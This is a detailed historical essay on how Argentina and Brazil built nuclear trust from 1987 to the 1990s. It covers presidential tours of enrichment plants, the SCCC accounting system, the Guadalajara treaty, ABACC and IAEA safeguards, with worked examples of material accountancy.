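Sarney arrived in Bariloche in July 1987 with an entourage of about a hundred people, according to Saracho. It was the coldest month of the year in Patagonia, and both presidents were very cold as they walked around the plant. They also ate there together. CNEA's technicians explained the process and answered questions. Ornstein, who took part in this visit and the next two, recalled that the presidents and many of their companions had trouble following the explanations.

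The hosts had decided beforehand what to withhold. Ornstein first said that guests generally had "unlimited access", then explained that CNEA showed them enough to judge the plant's size and capacity but withheld some details of manufacturing and development because they had commercial value. Brazilian engineers could ask for more, but they had no right to an answer. Ornstein did not list the withheld details, though the membranes, which CNEA had taken years to develop, would have been an obvious candidate.

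The presidents signed a declaration on 17 July at Viedma, on the Atlantic side of the same province. In the English text that the IAEA circulated, they called the visit "a landmark in the promotion of mutual confidence" and the plant "a legitimate source of pride for Argentine science and technology". They also praised the joint working group, the exchange of information and companies' involvement. They did not promise further visits or commit to curbing secrecy in their nuclear programmes, although Mallea and Spektor write in their introduction to the 2012 transcript that the presidents agreed at Pilcaniyeu to curb it.

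### Telling the other president first

Argentina and Brazil each had to disclose that they had a uranium enrichment plant before they could show it to the other. Each government made sure to tell the other country's president before the news became public.

Argentina did this first, in the last weeks of military rule under General Reynaldo Bignone. Bignone (1983), in *Letter, Argentinian President Bignone to Brazilian President Figueiredo*, announced "a highly important technological development" and promised that Argentina would use it only for peaceful purposes. He had reason to be careful. According to La Nación's retrospective on the rapprochement, *Un acercamiento histórico*, Brazilians were deeply suspicious of Argentine nuclear policy because CNEA and the navy ran it, not the foreign ministry.

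Brazil received very short notice. Figueiredo (1983) wrote from Dakar, in *Letter, Brazilian President Figueiredo to Argentinian President Bignone*, that he had received the message on the day it was dated, and *Folha* published his reply on 19 November. Argentina also wrote in advance to the IAEA and to every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Britain, with which it had been at war the year before. The other Latin American governments got only a briefing for their ambassadors in Buenos Aires, and Brazilian officials appreciated the difference.

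Figueiredo replied that he knew Argentina's intentions were exclusively peaceful. But Castro Neves said the news came as a surprise in Brasília, and Mallea and colleagues conclude that Brazil's nuclear establishment redoubled its own work on enrichment in response.

Brazil returned the courtesy in September 1987. Sarney telephoned Alfonsín to say that an envoy was coming, then sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero in an air force plane. Ricupero later said that Sarney had chosen someone from his own staff over a foreign ministry official to make the gesture personal. According to the Brazilian ambassador's account in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Cable on Ambassador Rubens Ricupero's Meetings with President Alfonsín* (1987), Ricupero reached the presidential residence on the afternoon of 3 September with a letter reporting that Brazilian scientists had mastered enrichment by centrifuge.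 Alfonsín stopped reading to say how pleased he was, and said he was "proud as a Latin American". Sarney announced the achievement publicly the next day.

Jorge Sábato, who dealt with nuclear matters at the Argentine foreign ministry, told Ricupero that the warning would help his government handle the interest the news was bound to arouse. Without it, Argentine ministers would have faced reporters' questions about a Brazilian bomb before they knew the facts. The day's notice also gave Alfonsín time to write to Sarney. In his letter, dated 4 September, he congratulated Sarney and repeated his conviction that the Brazilian programme was entirely peaceful. Brazil therefore had its main rival's written support on the day of the announcement.

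Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, counts these notices among the measures that built confidence, and they probably did. But he also writes that each government told the other "well before" the public announcement, when the warning came a day ahead at most. The announced achievements were by then almost three years old in Argentina's case and about five in Brazil's. Sarney's staff had briefed him on the secret Brazilian programme at the start of his presidency, so he knew about the centrifuges when he toured Pilcaniyeu, about seven weeks before he sent Ricupero to Alfonsín.

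### Aramar, April 1988

Alfonsín made the return visit, to Aramar, on 8 April 1988. The Wilson Center page wrongly dates it to April 1998, and an essay in the volume by Mallea and colleagues wrongly puts Alfonsín at a different Brazilian site, Resende, in 1986. The correct date and place appear in the declaration, which the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations sent to the Secretary-General a month later (Nogueira-Batista and Delpech (1988), in *Carta de fecha 10 de mayo de 1988 dirigida al Secretario General*).

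The Argentines had wondered whether the Brazilian navy would let them in, and in 2012 Ornstein asked his former counterparts what had happened. According to Castro Neves, neither the navy minister nor Othon Luiz Pereira da Silva, the officer who managed the navy's nuclear programme, raised any objection. Some lower-ranking naval engineers disliked the idea of Argentines seeing their work, but their superiors decided quickly and nobody contested the decision. It probably helped that the navy had good technology to show. Ornstein admitted that his side rather envied the centrifuges, which were more modern and effective than the gaseous diffusion technology at Pilcaniyeu.

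Alfonsín had a larger part at Aramar than Sarney had had at Pilcaniyeu. The two presidents inaugurated the centre together and started up a new unit of the enrichment plant. This was a clever move by the hosts, because an Argentine government would find it awkward to denounce a plant that its own president had helped to open. The ceremony provided little evidence about what the plant made, since the new unit had not yet produced anything and no Argentine would be there to measure its output when it soon did.

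Carasales records that political and technical advisers travelled with the presidents on these trips. In the Iperó declaration, the presidents also mentioned "complementary technical visits" to both plants. Specialists probably learned more on those visits than when accompanying the presidents, because they could stop at individual machines and ask follow-up questions.

The presidents went a little further at Iperó than they had at Viedma. They turned the working group into the Permanent Committee and decided to expand visits and exchanges of information "to increase knowledge of each other's nuclear programmes". But they did not specify the number of visits or the sites, and a host could still refuse any visit.

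### Ezeiza, November 1988

The last of the three visits took Sarney to CNEA's Radiochemical Process Laboratory at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, on 29 November 1988. The laboratory was a plutonium reprocessing plant that Argentina had begun building in 1979. Argentina had now shown Brazil its plants for both of the materials that can fuel a bomb. The presidents also signed a treaty on economic integration that day. Ornstein remembered the atmosphere at all three sites as entirely friendly.

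In the Ezeiza declaration, which the IAEA published in January 1989, the presidents stressed "the very great significance" of Sarney's visit. Their main announcement was a joint project to build a fast breeder reactor. They described the laboratory's work as the beginning of the fuel cycle for this new generation of reactors. Breeders can run on plutonium, so this description gave the laboratory a civilian purpose.

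The project failed. Ornstein traced the project to a senior CNEA specialist who had returned from India with the idea of spending ten years on a paper design before the two countries paid for a prototype. Brazil had only a couple of people who knew the field. Neither government was prepared to commit the money, and cuts to budgets and travel gradually ended the work.

The presidents' visits covered enrichment in both countries but reprocessing only in Argentina. They did not include a Brazilian plutonium laboratory, although Brazil had announced in December 1986 that it could produce plutonium on a laboratory scale.

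### What the guests could learn

Both enrichment plants were publicly known before a foreign president visited them. Argentina had announced its enrichment work almost four years before Sarney came, and Brazil had announced its success seven months before Alfonsín came. The visitors could still learn about the scale of the work, though they also had other ways to judge it. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the power supply at Pilcaniyeu, since gaseous diffusion needs a great deal of electricity to drive its compressors. He concluded that the supply was too small to enrich uranium in significant quantities. The visit allowed Brazilian engineers to check this kind of judgment against what they saw.

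A plant's size shows how much separation work it can do, but not what it makes. Suppose a plant can turn natural uranium into one tonne a year of reactor fuel at 4 per cent uranium-235, leaving 0.3 per cent in the waste. That much fuel would last a large power station only two or three weeks. Making it takes about 5,300 separative work units, the standard measure of separation work. A kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent takes about 193 units, so the same plant could instead make about 27 kilograms of it in a year, roughly the quantity the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

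A visitor could therefore estimate the size of such a plant perfectly and still not know whether its owner was making a trivial amount of fuel or enough material for a bomb each year. He could learn that only from a record of what had gone in and come out every month since the plant opened.

A plant's size is reassuring only when the plant is too small for either purpose, as seems to have been the case in 1987 and 1988. Mallea and colleagues found that officials on both sides took comfort from the lack of any industrial-scale plant. They leave open how Brazil would have reacted if it had believed Argentina could enrich on that scale. A tour of a plant ten or fifty times larger might have caused alarm.

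The visitors also had trouble interpreting what they saw. Ornstein said nobody could compare the plants directly because the two countries used different technologies. The Argentines went on believing that they were somewhat ahead. Ornstein came to think that Brazil had been ahead only after hearing the Brazilians at the 2012 meeting. If Ornstein, who went on all three visits, could misjudge which programme was more advanced, a president with an interpreter had little chance of doing better.

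The guests also saw only the sites on the programme. In August 1983, for example, Nazaré and a senior official of the Brazilian state company Nuclebrás toured nuclear facilities in Argentina, according to the chronology by Mallea and colleagues. Three months later the Argentine government revealed that it had been enriching uranium at a secret plant, which surprised the Brazilian government despite the August tour.

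The presidential visits left similar gaps. None of the three took the Argentines to Cachimbo, the site that had first caused the worry, or to the air force's work on laser enrichment. In September 1990 Brazil's science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the new president, Fernando Collor, had received a fifty-page classified document from the armed forces with plans for a nuclear weapons programme. An inspector would not have found that document either.

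It was also unclear whether Sarney spoke for Brazil's armed forces. He said in a 2005 interview that he had ordered the closure of the Cachimbo site and that the military had disobeyed him. Ornstein said this upset people in the Argentine nuclear sector, who had considered the matter settled. Castro Neves suspected Sarney of embellishing his role, because Sarney had known about the shafts since he took office. If Sarney's account is right, he could have been sincere when he hosted Alfonsín at Aramar and still been unable to guarantee what happened at another military site.

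### Theatre or costly signal

Sceptics could find plenty of evidence that the visits were for show. The presidents could not follow the technical explanations, toured plants that their hosts had prepared for them, and then signed texts praising each other's scientists. Carasales reports that foreign observers tended to see the nuclear rapprochement as a way to distract attention from two weapons programmes. He insists that the two governments were concerned with their own security and mutual trust, and were not trying to address international worries at that stage.

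The visits clearly had a foreign audience, though this doesn't make them insincere. The two countries sent the Viedma declaration to the Secretary-General three weeks after they signed it (United Nations, *Letter dated 7 August 1987 from the Chargés d'affaires a.i*, 1987), and later asked the IAEA to circulate the whole series of declarations. Saracho said that he and his colleagues wanted favourable coverage in the international press and "a clear message to the wider world".

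Carasales is more accurate when he writes that until 1989 the words "inspection", "control" and "safeguarding" did not appear in any document the two governments signed, while they wrote repeatedly of confidence. This is not quite literally true, because both Protocol 17 of 1986 and the Iperó declaration list "safeguards techniques" as a field of technical cooperation. But he is right in substance, since the governments had agreed only to joint technical work in that field. "Mutual confidence", by contrast, appears in all four nuclear declarations from December 1986 to November 1988.

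The opposing view is that the visits were costly signals, meaning gestures that reveal a government's intentions because one with worse intentions would have been unwilling to make them. This was true of opening Pilcaniyeu to some extent. If CNEA had planned to make weapons uranium there, it would have been unwise to show Brazilian engineers the layout and let them come back, because they might have noticed a change. Brazil ran the same risk at Aramar. But a government that planned to make its weapons uranium somewhere else would have lost nothing by holding a tour, which might even have drawn attention away from the other site.

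The visits were therefore weak evidence that neither country wanted a bomb. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017), a history based on archives in both countries, concludes that neither government seriously pursued one, although many papers on Brazil's secret programme remain closed. If this is right, the guests' impression was accurate, but they could not have established it from a tour.

The visits were better evidence that the presidents could persuade reluctant institutions to open their doors. This was politically easier for Alfonsín, since CNEA did not resist and the Argentine armed forces were weak after their defeat in the Falklands. Sarney depended on his generals and had to overrule the head of his own nuclear commission, so opening Aramar was harder for him. The visit there showed the Argentines that Brazil's civilian government could get access to a naval enrichment site, which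 they had openly doubted. After the visits, each side also had specialists who had been inside the other's most sensitive plants and knew the people who ran them.

Other governments were harder to reassure, because they had not been on the tours and had no figures to examine. Pereira (2017), a dissertation on the rapprochement, finds that Brazil's secret programme also remained a liability in relations between the two countries until 1988, and that the remaining mistrust ended only when they institutionalised their cooperation over the next three years. By 1990, Carasales writes, policymakers in both capitals had concluded that other countries would want some concrete form of verification. Nazaré had warned Sarney that visits would lead to demands for more openness, and a demand for inspectors came next.

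## The common accounting system of 1990

Raúl Alfonsín left office in July 1989 and José Sarney in March 1990. Many observers doubted that nuclear cooperation would outlast their presidencies, since it had been so much their personal project and the opposition had won the election in both countries. But their successors, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil, went further. By the end of 1990 they had agreed to keep common accounts of all their countries' nuclear material and to let each other's inspectors check them.

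Menem visited Brazil in August 1989, a month after taking office, and assured Sarney that he supported the nuclear talks. Collor went to Buenos Aires in July 1990, where he and Menem reaffirmed the declarations their predecessors had signed. Menem also chose to align Argentina closely with the United States after a century of cool relations. Carasales thinks some difficult nuclear decisions were easier because Menem knew that Washington would welcome them.

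### Collor and the armed forces

Collor had a harder task at home, because the Brazilian armed forces still ran much of the nuclear programme. He began by replacing Rex Nazaré, the head of the nuclear commission, who had advised Sarney against the exchange of visits, with José Luiz de Santana Carvalho. The Wilson Center credits Santana Carvalho with a very important role in dismantling the parallel programme. The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1992) shows him presiding over the agency's General Conference in September 1991, although Brazil had refused for two decades to let the agency inspect its home-built plants.

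On 18 September 1990 Collor flew officials and photographers to the air force base at Cachimbo. He threw a shovelful of cement into a shaft four feet wide and 1,050 feet deep while the heads of the three armed services watched. Foreign newspapers reported that Brazil had uncovered and stopped a military plan to build a bomb.

Brazilians who had been in or near the government gave a Carnegie researcher a less dramatic account for Arms Control Wonk's *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (2014). They said Collor's officials had found the shafts useless for a test because they had water at the bottom, had no cabling and were not vertical. One former official called them "in effect, a hoax", drilled by officers to show progress and win money for their projects. The fifty-page military document that supposedly alarmed Collor has never surfaced, and some of these witnesses suspected it was only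 a rumour. The witnesses were speaking more than twenty years later and may have wanted to play down an embarrassing episode, but their description of the shafts fits what Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves said about the groundwater there.

Sealing the shaft therefore barely limited what Brazil could build, but it showed Argentina and the United States that a civilian president could take his military chiefs to their own secret site and shut it in front of the cameras.

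Later that month Collor told the United Nations General Assembly that Brazil was giving up peaceful nuclear explosions. This was a larger concession, because Brazil had long defended its right to them. On 1 October he explained the decision to President George H. W. Bush in New York. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation with President Collor of Brazil* (1990) records that he wanted to remove the article of the Treaty of Tlatelolco that allowed such explosions. He also said he had learned of the shaft before the trip, although *Folha de São Paulo* had reported it four years earlier.

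### Why mutual trust did not satisfy other countries

Collor also talked to Bush about a retired Brazilian air force brigadier with top secret knowledge who had gone to work in Baghdad. Iraq had invaded Kuwait two months before they spoke. Collor said the man had acquired his information "when we wanted to be a nuclear power". The phrase comes from an American note of a conversation held through interpreters, and Collor may only have meant mastery of the technology. Even so, foreign governments could reasonably wonder what else Brazilian officers knew and had made, which helps to explain why they wanted more than speeches.

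Argentina and Brazil could not remove such doubts by trusting each other more. As Carasales points out, outsiders could even suspect two friendly neighbours of covering for each other.

These suspicions cost money. A Spanish-language book chapter, *Un exitoso sistema de control*, quotes officials who spoke in 1991. An Argentine official said his country was competing for a small share of the market in research reactors and that foreign pressure was obstructing its business with Algeria and Albania. A Brazilian official was most concerned about American limits on the sale of supercomputers. An official at CNEA warned that the whole programme was in grave danger from budget problems unless Argentina opened up to the world.

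In the 1970s both governments responded to foreign restrictions by developing technology on their own. By 1990 they were short of money and needed foreign buyers, lenders and suppliers. The Brazilian official said that even the navy, which had blocked similar initiatives, now supported an agreement.

### The three decisions of November 1990

Menem and Collor met at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990. They invited Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and the head of the agency that oversees the Treaty of Tlatelolco to watch them sign. In their declaration, the presidents made three decisions:

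1. They approved the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as the SCCC, for all nuclear activities in both countries.
2. They would negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA that used the SCCC as its basis.
3. Once they had concluded that agreement, they would work to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for both countries, and to update its text.

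The two governments meant to settle their own system first, then get the IAEA to accept it, and only afterwards join Tlatelolco, a regional treaty whose inspection rules they considered too intrusive. The English translation in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, which Burns (1990) sent to members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says they were to act on Tlatelolco "pending the conclusion" of the IAEA agreement, which suggests that they would not wait for it. However, the Spanish original in the same file has *una vez concluido* ("once concluded"), and the Portuguese text published by FUNAG (1990), the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation, agrees.

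Carasales writes that the declaration also created ABACC, but the declaration does not mention an agency. The two governments set one up by treaty eight months later.

In his speech at the signing, Collor said the common system would cover enrichment and reprocessing. This mattered because "all nuclear activities" included the Brazilian navy's plant at Aramar as well as Pilcaniyeu and Ezeiza. He also complained that "unfounded" foreign restrictions had harmed Brazil and Argentina morally and economically. The White House (1990) applauded the declaration the next day and said it expected a full-scope IAEA agreement to follow soon. At both countries' request, the IAEA sent its members the declaration and then, on 20 December, the presidents' speeches (IAEA, *Argentine-Brazilian Declaration of Common Nuclear Policy*, 1990).

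### The draft and the 45-day timetable

The presidents could approve an accounting system that day because the Permanent Committee had already prepared one. Nuclear Engineering International argues that the committee's regular meetings let technical experts shape the policy. One of the drafters, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, recalled that the group met five or six times in 1990. He said that from July or August to November, he and his colleagues never heard about international safeguards or a new agency. They thought they were writing rules for two countries to inspect each other.

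*Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo et al., 2024) reports that the first version of the SCCC followed the IAEA's older model, which both countries already knew from agreements covering individual imported plants. When they decided to accept full-scope safeguards, they had to rewrite the SCCC to match the newer model, which covers a country's entire stock of nuclear material.

Menem and Collor gave their officials 45 days, until 12 January 1991, to complete a first stage. The two countries had to

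- exchange descriptive lists of all their nuclear facilities
- exchange declarations of their initial inventories of nuclear material
- carry out the first reciprocal inspections, of each other's central record systems
- show the IAEA the new system of records and reports, so that it would fit with what both countries already sent to Vienna.

It is unclear whether Argentina and Brazil met the deadline. In the first inspections, the inspectors were to examine only central registers, not yet the plants. The lists were a bigger change. Governments had previously kept plants secret by not mentioning them, but from 1991 leaving a plant off the list would mean giving the other country a false declaration.

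### How the system works

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes material accountancy as a cornerstone of safeguards. As in a warehouse stocktake, each site records what comes in and goes out, measures what it has left, and explains any difference. In the rewritten version of the SCCC, which inspectors still use, the work begins with a national authority in each country, which licenses plants, collects operators' reports, and sets rules on how accurately operators must measure their material and how often they must take stock. The rules are the same in both countries. A national authority could not reassure a neighbour by itself, though; in 1990 CNEA was still supervising plants that it also ran.

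Operators next must describe each plant in a technical questionnaire. Inspectors use the answers to work out where material enters, where it could leave and where to measure it. ABACC pairs the questionnaire with an application manual, which sets out the exact checks for that plant. Inspectors later return to confirm that the questionnaire is still accurate. If engineers had reconnected a cascade to enrich uranium further, they would have had to report the change or hide it from people who knew the original layout. A national authority worried about industrial secrets can ask inspectors to read sensitive information at a site it chooses.

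To account for nuclear material, operators divide their plants into material balance areas, where they can measure all the material that crosses the boundary and periodically measure all the material inside. A storeroom for cylinders of uranium hexafluoride could be one area and the cascade hall another. If material disappears, inspectors then know roughly where to look. The IAEA's model agreement recommends using physical containment to mark the boundaries.

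Within each area, the operator records every receipt and shipment and reports them to the national authority. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the material present. The reports then go to the inspectors, who compare them with the plant's own records.

The amount of checking depends on the category of material, because a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium could be much closer to use in a weapon than a tonne of natural uranium. Gonzalez and colleagues list the factors that determine how often inspectors visit, including the share of uranium-235, the size of the stock, the plant's throughput, and the time needed to convert the material for a weapon.

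Finally, Brazilian inspectors go to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors go to Brazilian ones. They audit the books, count and weigh containers, and use instruments to measure the uranium inside without opening them. They also take samples, which a laboratory in the other country can analyse, and check the seals and cameras that monitor the material between inspections. If the figures disagree, they try to find out why before they leave the plant. *Un exitoso sistema de control* distinguishes such discrepancies from more serious anomalies, such as a refusal to let inspectors in, an unreported change to a plant or interference with a camera.

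### Four missing kilograms

At the end of each accounting period, the operator and the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

**material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left. If its staff measure only 1,046 kg, the material unaccounted for is 1,000 + 200 − 150 − 1,046 = 4 kg.

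Someone may have stolen those 4 kg, but the material may also be stuck inside the pipes or may never have existed. Scales and samples are never exact, so a plant's records and measurements will rarely match perfectly, even if nothing was stolen. Whether 4 kg is alarming depends on how accurate the measurements are.

Say the typical error (the standard deviation) in measuring each inventory is 2 kg, and the receipts and shipments are exact. The opening and closing errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of 2² + 2², or about 2.8 kg. The missing 4 kg is only 1.4 times the typical error in the balance. With normally distributed errors, a plant that had diverted nothing would show an apparent loss at least this large about one time in thirteen. An inspector responsible for dozens of balances would see several such losses a year and could not accuse anyone on that basis.

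With a typical error of 0.5 kg, the combined error falls to about 0.7 kg, and the missing amount is nearly six times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 130 million balances. The inspector would have good reason to look for a leak, a clerical mistake or a diversion.

A thief might take 1 kg a year from the less accurate plant without anyone noticing in a single balance. But each year's closing inventory is the next year's opening inventory, so the errors in the intermediate inventories cancel when inspectors add the balances together. After ten years, 10 kg would be missing, while the combined error would still be about 2.8 kg. Without theft, a loss that large would appear in only about one in 5,000 ten-year periods. In practice, errors in measuring shipments accumulate and make the test less powerful, but theft is still much harder to hide in continuous accounts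 than in a single stocktake.

The type of material matters too. Four kilograms of natural uranium contain about 28 grams of uranium-235, a trivial amount. Four kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contain about a seventh of the uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

Weight alone is also a poor guide at an enrichment plant. Its operators could turn a tonne of natural uranium into about 4.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium and 995.4 kg of waste, and the accounts would still balance because the total weight would be the same. Inspectors therefore have to measure the enrichment of the uranium as well as its weight, and keep a separate account of the uranium-235.

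An operator might also lie about the closing inventory. If the plant's staff wrote down 1,050 kg, the formula would give zero whatever was in the storeroom. Inspectors can guard against this by measuring a random sample of containers themselves. If 4 cylinders out of 100 are fakes, an inspector who tests 10 has about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one, and one who tests 50 has a 94 per cent chance. The reassurance the accounts give therefore depends heavily on how many containers the host lets a foreigner test.

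### Undeclared material

Under the SCCC, inspectors could compare this month's enrichment with last month's, find a broken seal, or notice that one plant had shipped more than another had received, which a visiting president could not do. A government that wanted to use a declared plant for weapons would have had to deceive the same foreign specialists repeatedly.

The accounts were much less useful for detecting material that had never been entered in them. Every balance starts from an opening inventory, and the first one was whatever each government chose to declare. Both countries had been enriching uranium since the early 1980s, and neither had let outsiders track what its plants produced. If one of them had set aside 10 kg of enriched uranium before the exchange of inventories and left it out of its declaration, all its later balances could have been perfect without revealing the hidden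 material.

Inspectors could test the first declaration to some extent by comparing the waste on site with the declared product, or by checking the plant's past electricity bills. Making 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent from natural uranium produces about 217 kg of waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235. But a government prepared to hide the product could also have hidden the waste and altered the records. Imported material was easier to trace than uranium a country had enriched itself, because a foreign supplier might have records of it. Chinese records, for example, could in principle show how much highly enriched uranium Brazil had bought.

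A secret plant was an even bigger problem, because inspectors visited declared sites. *Un exitoso sistema de control* states that the SCCC also takes account of the possible use of undeclared material, which may be true of how inspectors plan their checks at known sites. But Gonzalez and colleagues, who work for ABACC, write that its inspections verify the inventories and activities that the two countries declare. The system also counts uranium only once it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. A government could in theory have diverted ore concentrate before that point and purified it at an undeclared site.

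In 1991 inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq, whose declared material had been passing IAEA checks for years. Argentina and Brazil were in a better position, partly because their enrichment plants were still small when they disclosed their records. Neither known plant could have produced much enriched uranium that the first inventory missed. If the two countries had waited until both had enriched uranium on an industrial scale for ten years, the same gap in the records could have hidden enough for several bombs.

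## The Guadalajara Agreement and the agency that applies it

The accounting system that Menem and Collor approved in 1990 rested on a declaration, which a later president could have dropped without breaking any law. On 18 July 1991 they put the system into a treaty at Guadalajara, Mexico, where Latin American leaders were meeting those of Spain and Portugal. Menem and Collor signed both documents, though some later accounts name other presidents. MercoPress' *Argentina and Brazil celebrate 25th anniversary of accord which buried nuclear rivalry* (2016) correctly names the two who signed the treaty. The IAEA sent its members the text, *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), at both governments' request.

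### What the two countries promised

In Article 1, Argentina and Brazil undertake to use all nuclear material and facilities under their control only for peaceful purposes. They had said much the same in 1985, but without defining "peaceful". The treaty defines it by banning the testing, manufacture and acquisition of nuclear weapons. The ban also covers receiving, storing or deploying them, as the American non-profit NTI notes in its summary, so neither country could host an ally's weapons.

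Article 1 also bans peaceful nuclear explosions, on the ground that "at present no technical distinction can be made" between a peaceful device and a military one. The Brazilian diplomat Roberto Abdenur had made this argument privately in 1984. The ban applies only as long as the two kinds of device cannot be told apart. This let both governments give up the explosions without admitting they had been wrong to claim a right to them.

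The next clauses preserve the two countries' rights to do nuclear research, guard their industrial secrets, and use nuclear energy to drive vehicles of any kind, including submarines. In an explanatory note published by FUNAG (1991), the Brazilian foreign ministry stressed that the treaty treats propulsion as a peaceful use and does not restrict it. Brazil's navy would hardly have accepted the treaty otherwise. The ministry also hoped that the treaty would improve Brazil's bad reputation in the trade in sensitive technology.

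If one country seriously breaches the treaty, the other may end it or suspend all or part of it, and must notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The treaty provides no fines or sanctions. A country that cheated would risk being publicly exposed and leaving its neighbour free to build a bomb, which may be the strongest deterrent available between two countries. But a government that ended the treaty would lose its inspectors' access to the other's plants just when it most wanted to know what was happening inside them.

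Both congresses approved the treaty, and it took effect on 12 December 1991, five months after the signing. Marzo (2025), the Brazilian engineer who heads ABACC in alternate years, takes this speed as a sign of strong political support. With congressional approval, the promises no longer depended on two presidents. The treaty stayed in force when Collor lost office over a corruption scandal the following year. According to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), this binding commitment served as a substitute for the NPT and made a full agreement with the IAEA possible.

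### Inspectors from the other side

The treaty created ABACC to run the common accounting system. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a Commission of four members, two from each country, and a Secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, with eleven support staff. The Commission sets the guidelines and supervises the Secretariat, which organises the inspections from Rio de Janeiro. An Argentine and a Brazilian serve as Secretary and Deputy Secretary, swapping posts each year.

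Each government nominates inspectors from its own nuclear industry, the Commission appoints them, and the Secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them permanently. Argentines inspect only Brazilian plants, and vice versa. An engineer who handles uranium at work knows where it could go missing, and he also knows that colleagues of the people he is inspecting will soon inspect plants in his own country. The drawback of using such engineers is that they would also recognise valuable trade secrets they saw during an inspection.

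Carasales writes that foreign inspectors are always hard to accept, and much harder if they come only from a former rival: "For Argentina to accept inspections by Brazil or vice versa was too much." The two governments needed an agency, he explains, because a body that belonged to both countries was easier to accept.

The inspector who checks the cylinders at Pilcaniyeu is Brazilian, but during the mission he works for ABACC. He returns to its headquarters to write his report, and the Secretariat assesses it and sends the result to the Argentine authorities. An awkward question about missing uranium therefore comes from an agency that Argentina half owns, and Argentina can answer it without making a concession to Brazil. The inspector presumably remembers what he saw when he goes back to his ordinary job, and this helps reassure Brazil.

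One drawback of equal numbers is that neither country can outvote the other on the Commission, so the Commission would struggle to rule against a member that denied an accusation. ABACC has never had to deal with such a case.

Few regional safeguards systems are comparable to ABACC's. In its statement to a 2025 meeting on the NPT, ABACC (2025) named only one other, Euratom, which covers 27 European countries.

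### Bringing in the IAEA and joining the older treaties

Foreign governments had no seat in ABACC and no way to check its work. On 13 December 1991, the day after the bilateral treaty took effect, Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA in Vienna, with Menem and Collor present. This Quadripartite Agreement puts all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards (IAEA, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991, reproduced by the Centre for International Law in Singapore).

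Carasales reports an "unspoken understanding" among the negotiators that the obligations would be virtually identical to those of NPT members. Argentina and Brazil thus accepted the inspections they had resisted for more than twenty years, but under an agreement that they had asked for and that was based on their own accounting system.

The IAEA checks ABACC's findings and must also make its own measurements. The two agencies are supposed to reach separate conclusions without duplicating work. In practice, they inspect plants together and share much of their equipment. Of the 80 surveillance cameras installed in the two countries at the end of 2024, ABACC owned 47. Sharing saves money and spares plant operators a second round of visits. But a faulty or doctored shared camera could mislead both agencies, so their conclusions are less independent than they would be if the agencies inspected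 completely separately.

The agreement contains several protections for secrets:

- The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must keep it confidential.
- As under the common accounting system, a government can have inspectors read sensitive design documents on site.
- The two countries can object to individual IAEA inspectors, though if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's Board of Governors can take up the matter.

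The agreement also provides stronger enforcement than the bilateral treaty. NTI notes that the IAEA would refer a country it found in breach to the UN Security Council.

The Quadripartite Agreement did not enter into force until 4 March 1994, more than two years after it was signed. Carasales blames the delay largely on Brazil, where an active lobby opposed both this agreement and the Treaty of Tlatelolco. ABACC had begun inspections in 1992, so for most of the next two years inspectors from the rival country were the only outsiders with a right to check the home-built enrichment plants.

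Before fully joining the Treaty of Tlatelolco, Argentina and Brazil wanted its text changed as they had announced in 1990. Together with Chile, they objected mainly to the power of the treaty's regional agency to carry out special inspections. They thought the agency lacked the staff and equipment for these inspections, whereas the IAEA had both. The treaty's members unanimously approved amendments in August 1992. Argentina ratified the treaty on 18 January 1994, and Brazil accepted the amendments and waived the remaining conditions on 30 May.

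By then, both countries already had obligations at least as strict as those of NPT members. Brazilian officials concluded that joining the treaty was therefore unnecessary, while the Argentines saw no reason left to stay out. Argentina's Congress approved the NPT on 23 December 1994 with only token resistance, and the government completed its accession in February 1995. Carasales predicted that year that Brazil would follow in the long run, and it did in September 1998. Neither country had to accept a new set of inspections, because the IAEA agreed that the Quadripartite Agreement already met the NPT's requirements.

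### A year of inspections

ABACC had completed 1,000 inspections by 2000 and 3,000 by 2018, according to its *Messages from the Secretaries*. Its 2024 annual report breaks down that year's work by country.

| ABACC in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Unannounced inspections, included above | 2 | 15 | 17 |
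| Visits to check plant designs | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The summary of the same report mistakenly gives the number of facilities as 76. For 2025, ABACC lists 119 inspections at 75 facilities, with 98 inspectors available.

The system is small. Its 543 inspector-days in 2024 averaged one or two people inspecting per day, across two countries with eight power reactors built or planned. ABACC called on 55 of its 100 inspectors that year. They took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis, and 56 surface swabs, on which a laboratory can find single particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. They spent far more time on Brazil than on Argentina, partly because Brazil's Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel into dry storage between April and September and inspectors had to be there almost continuously.

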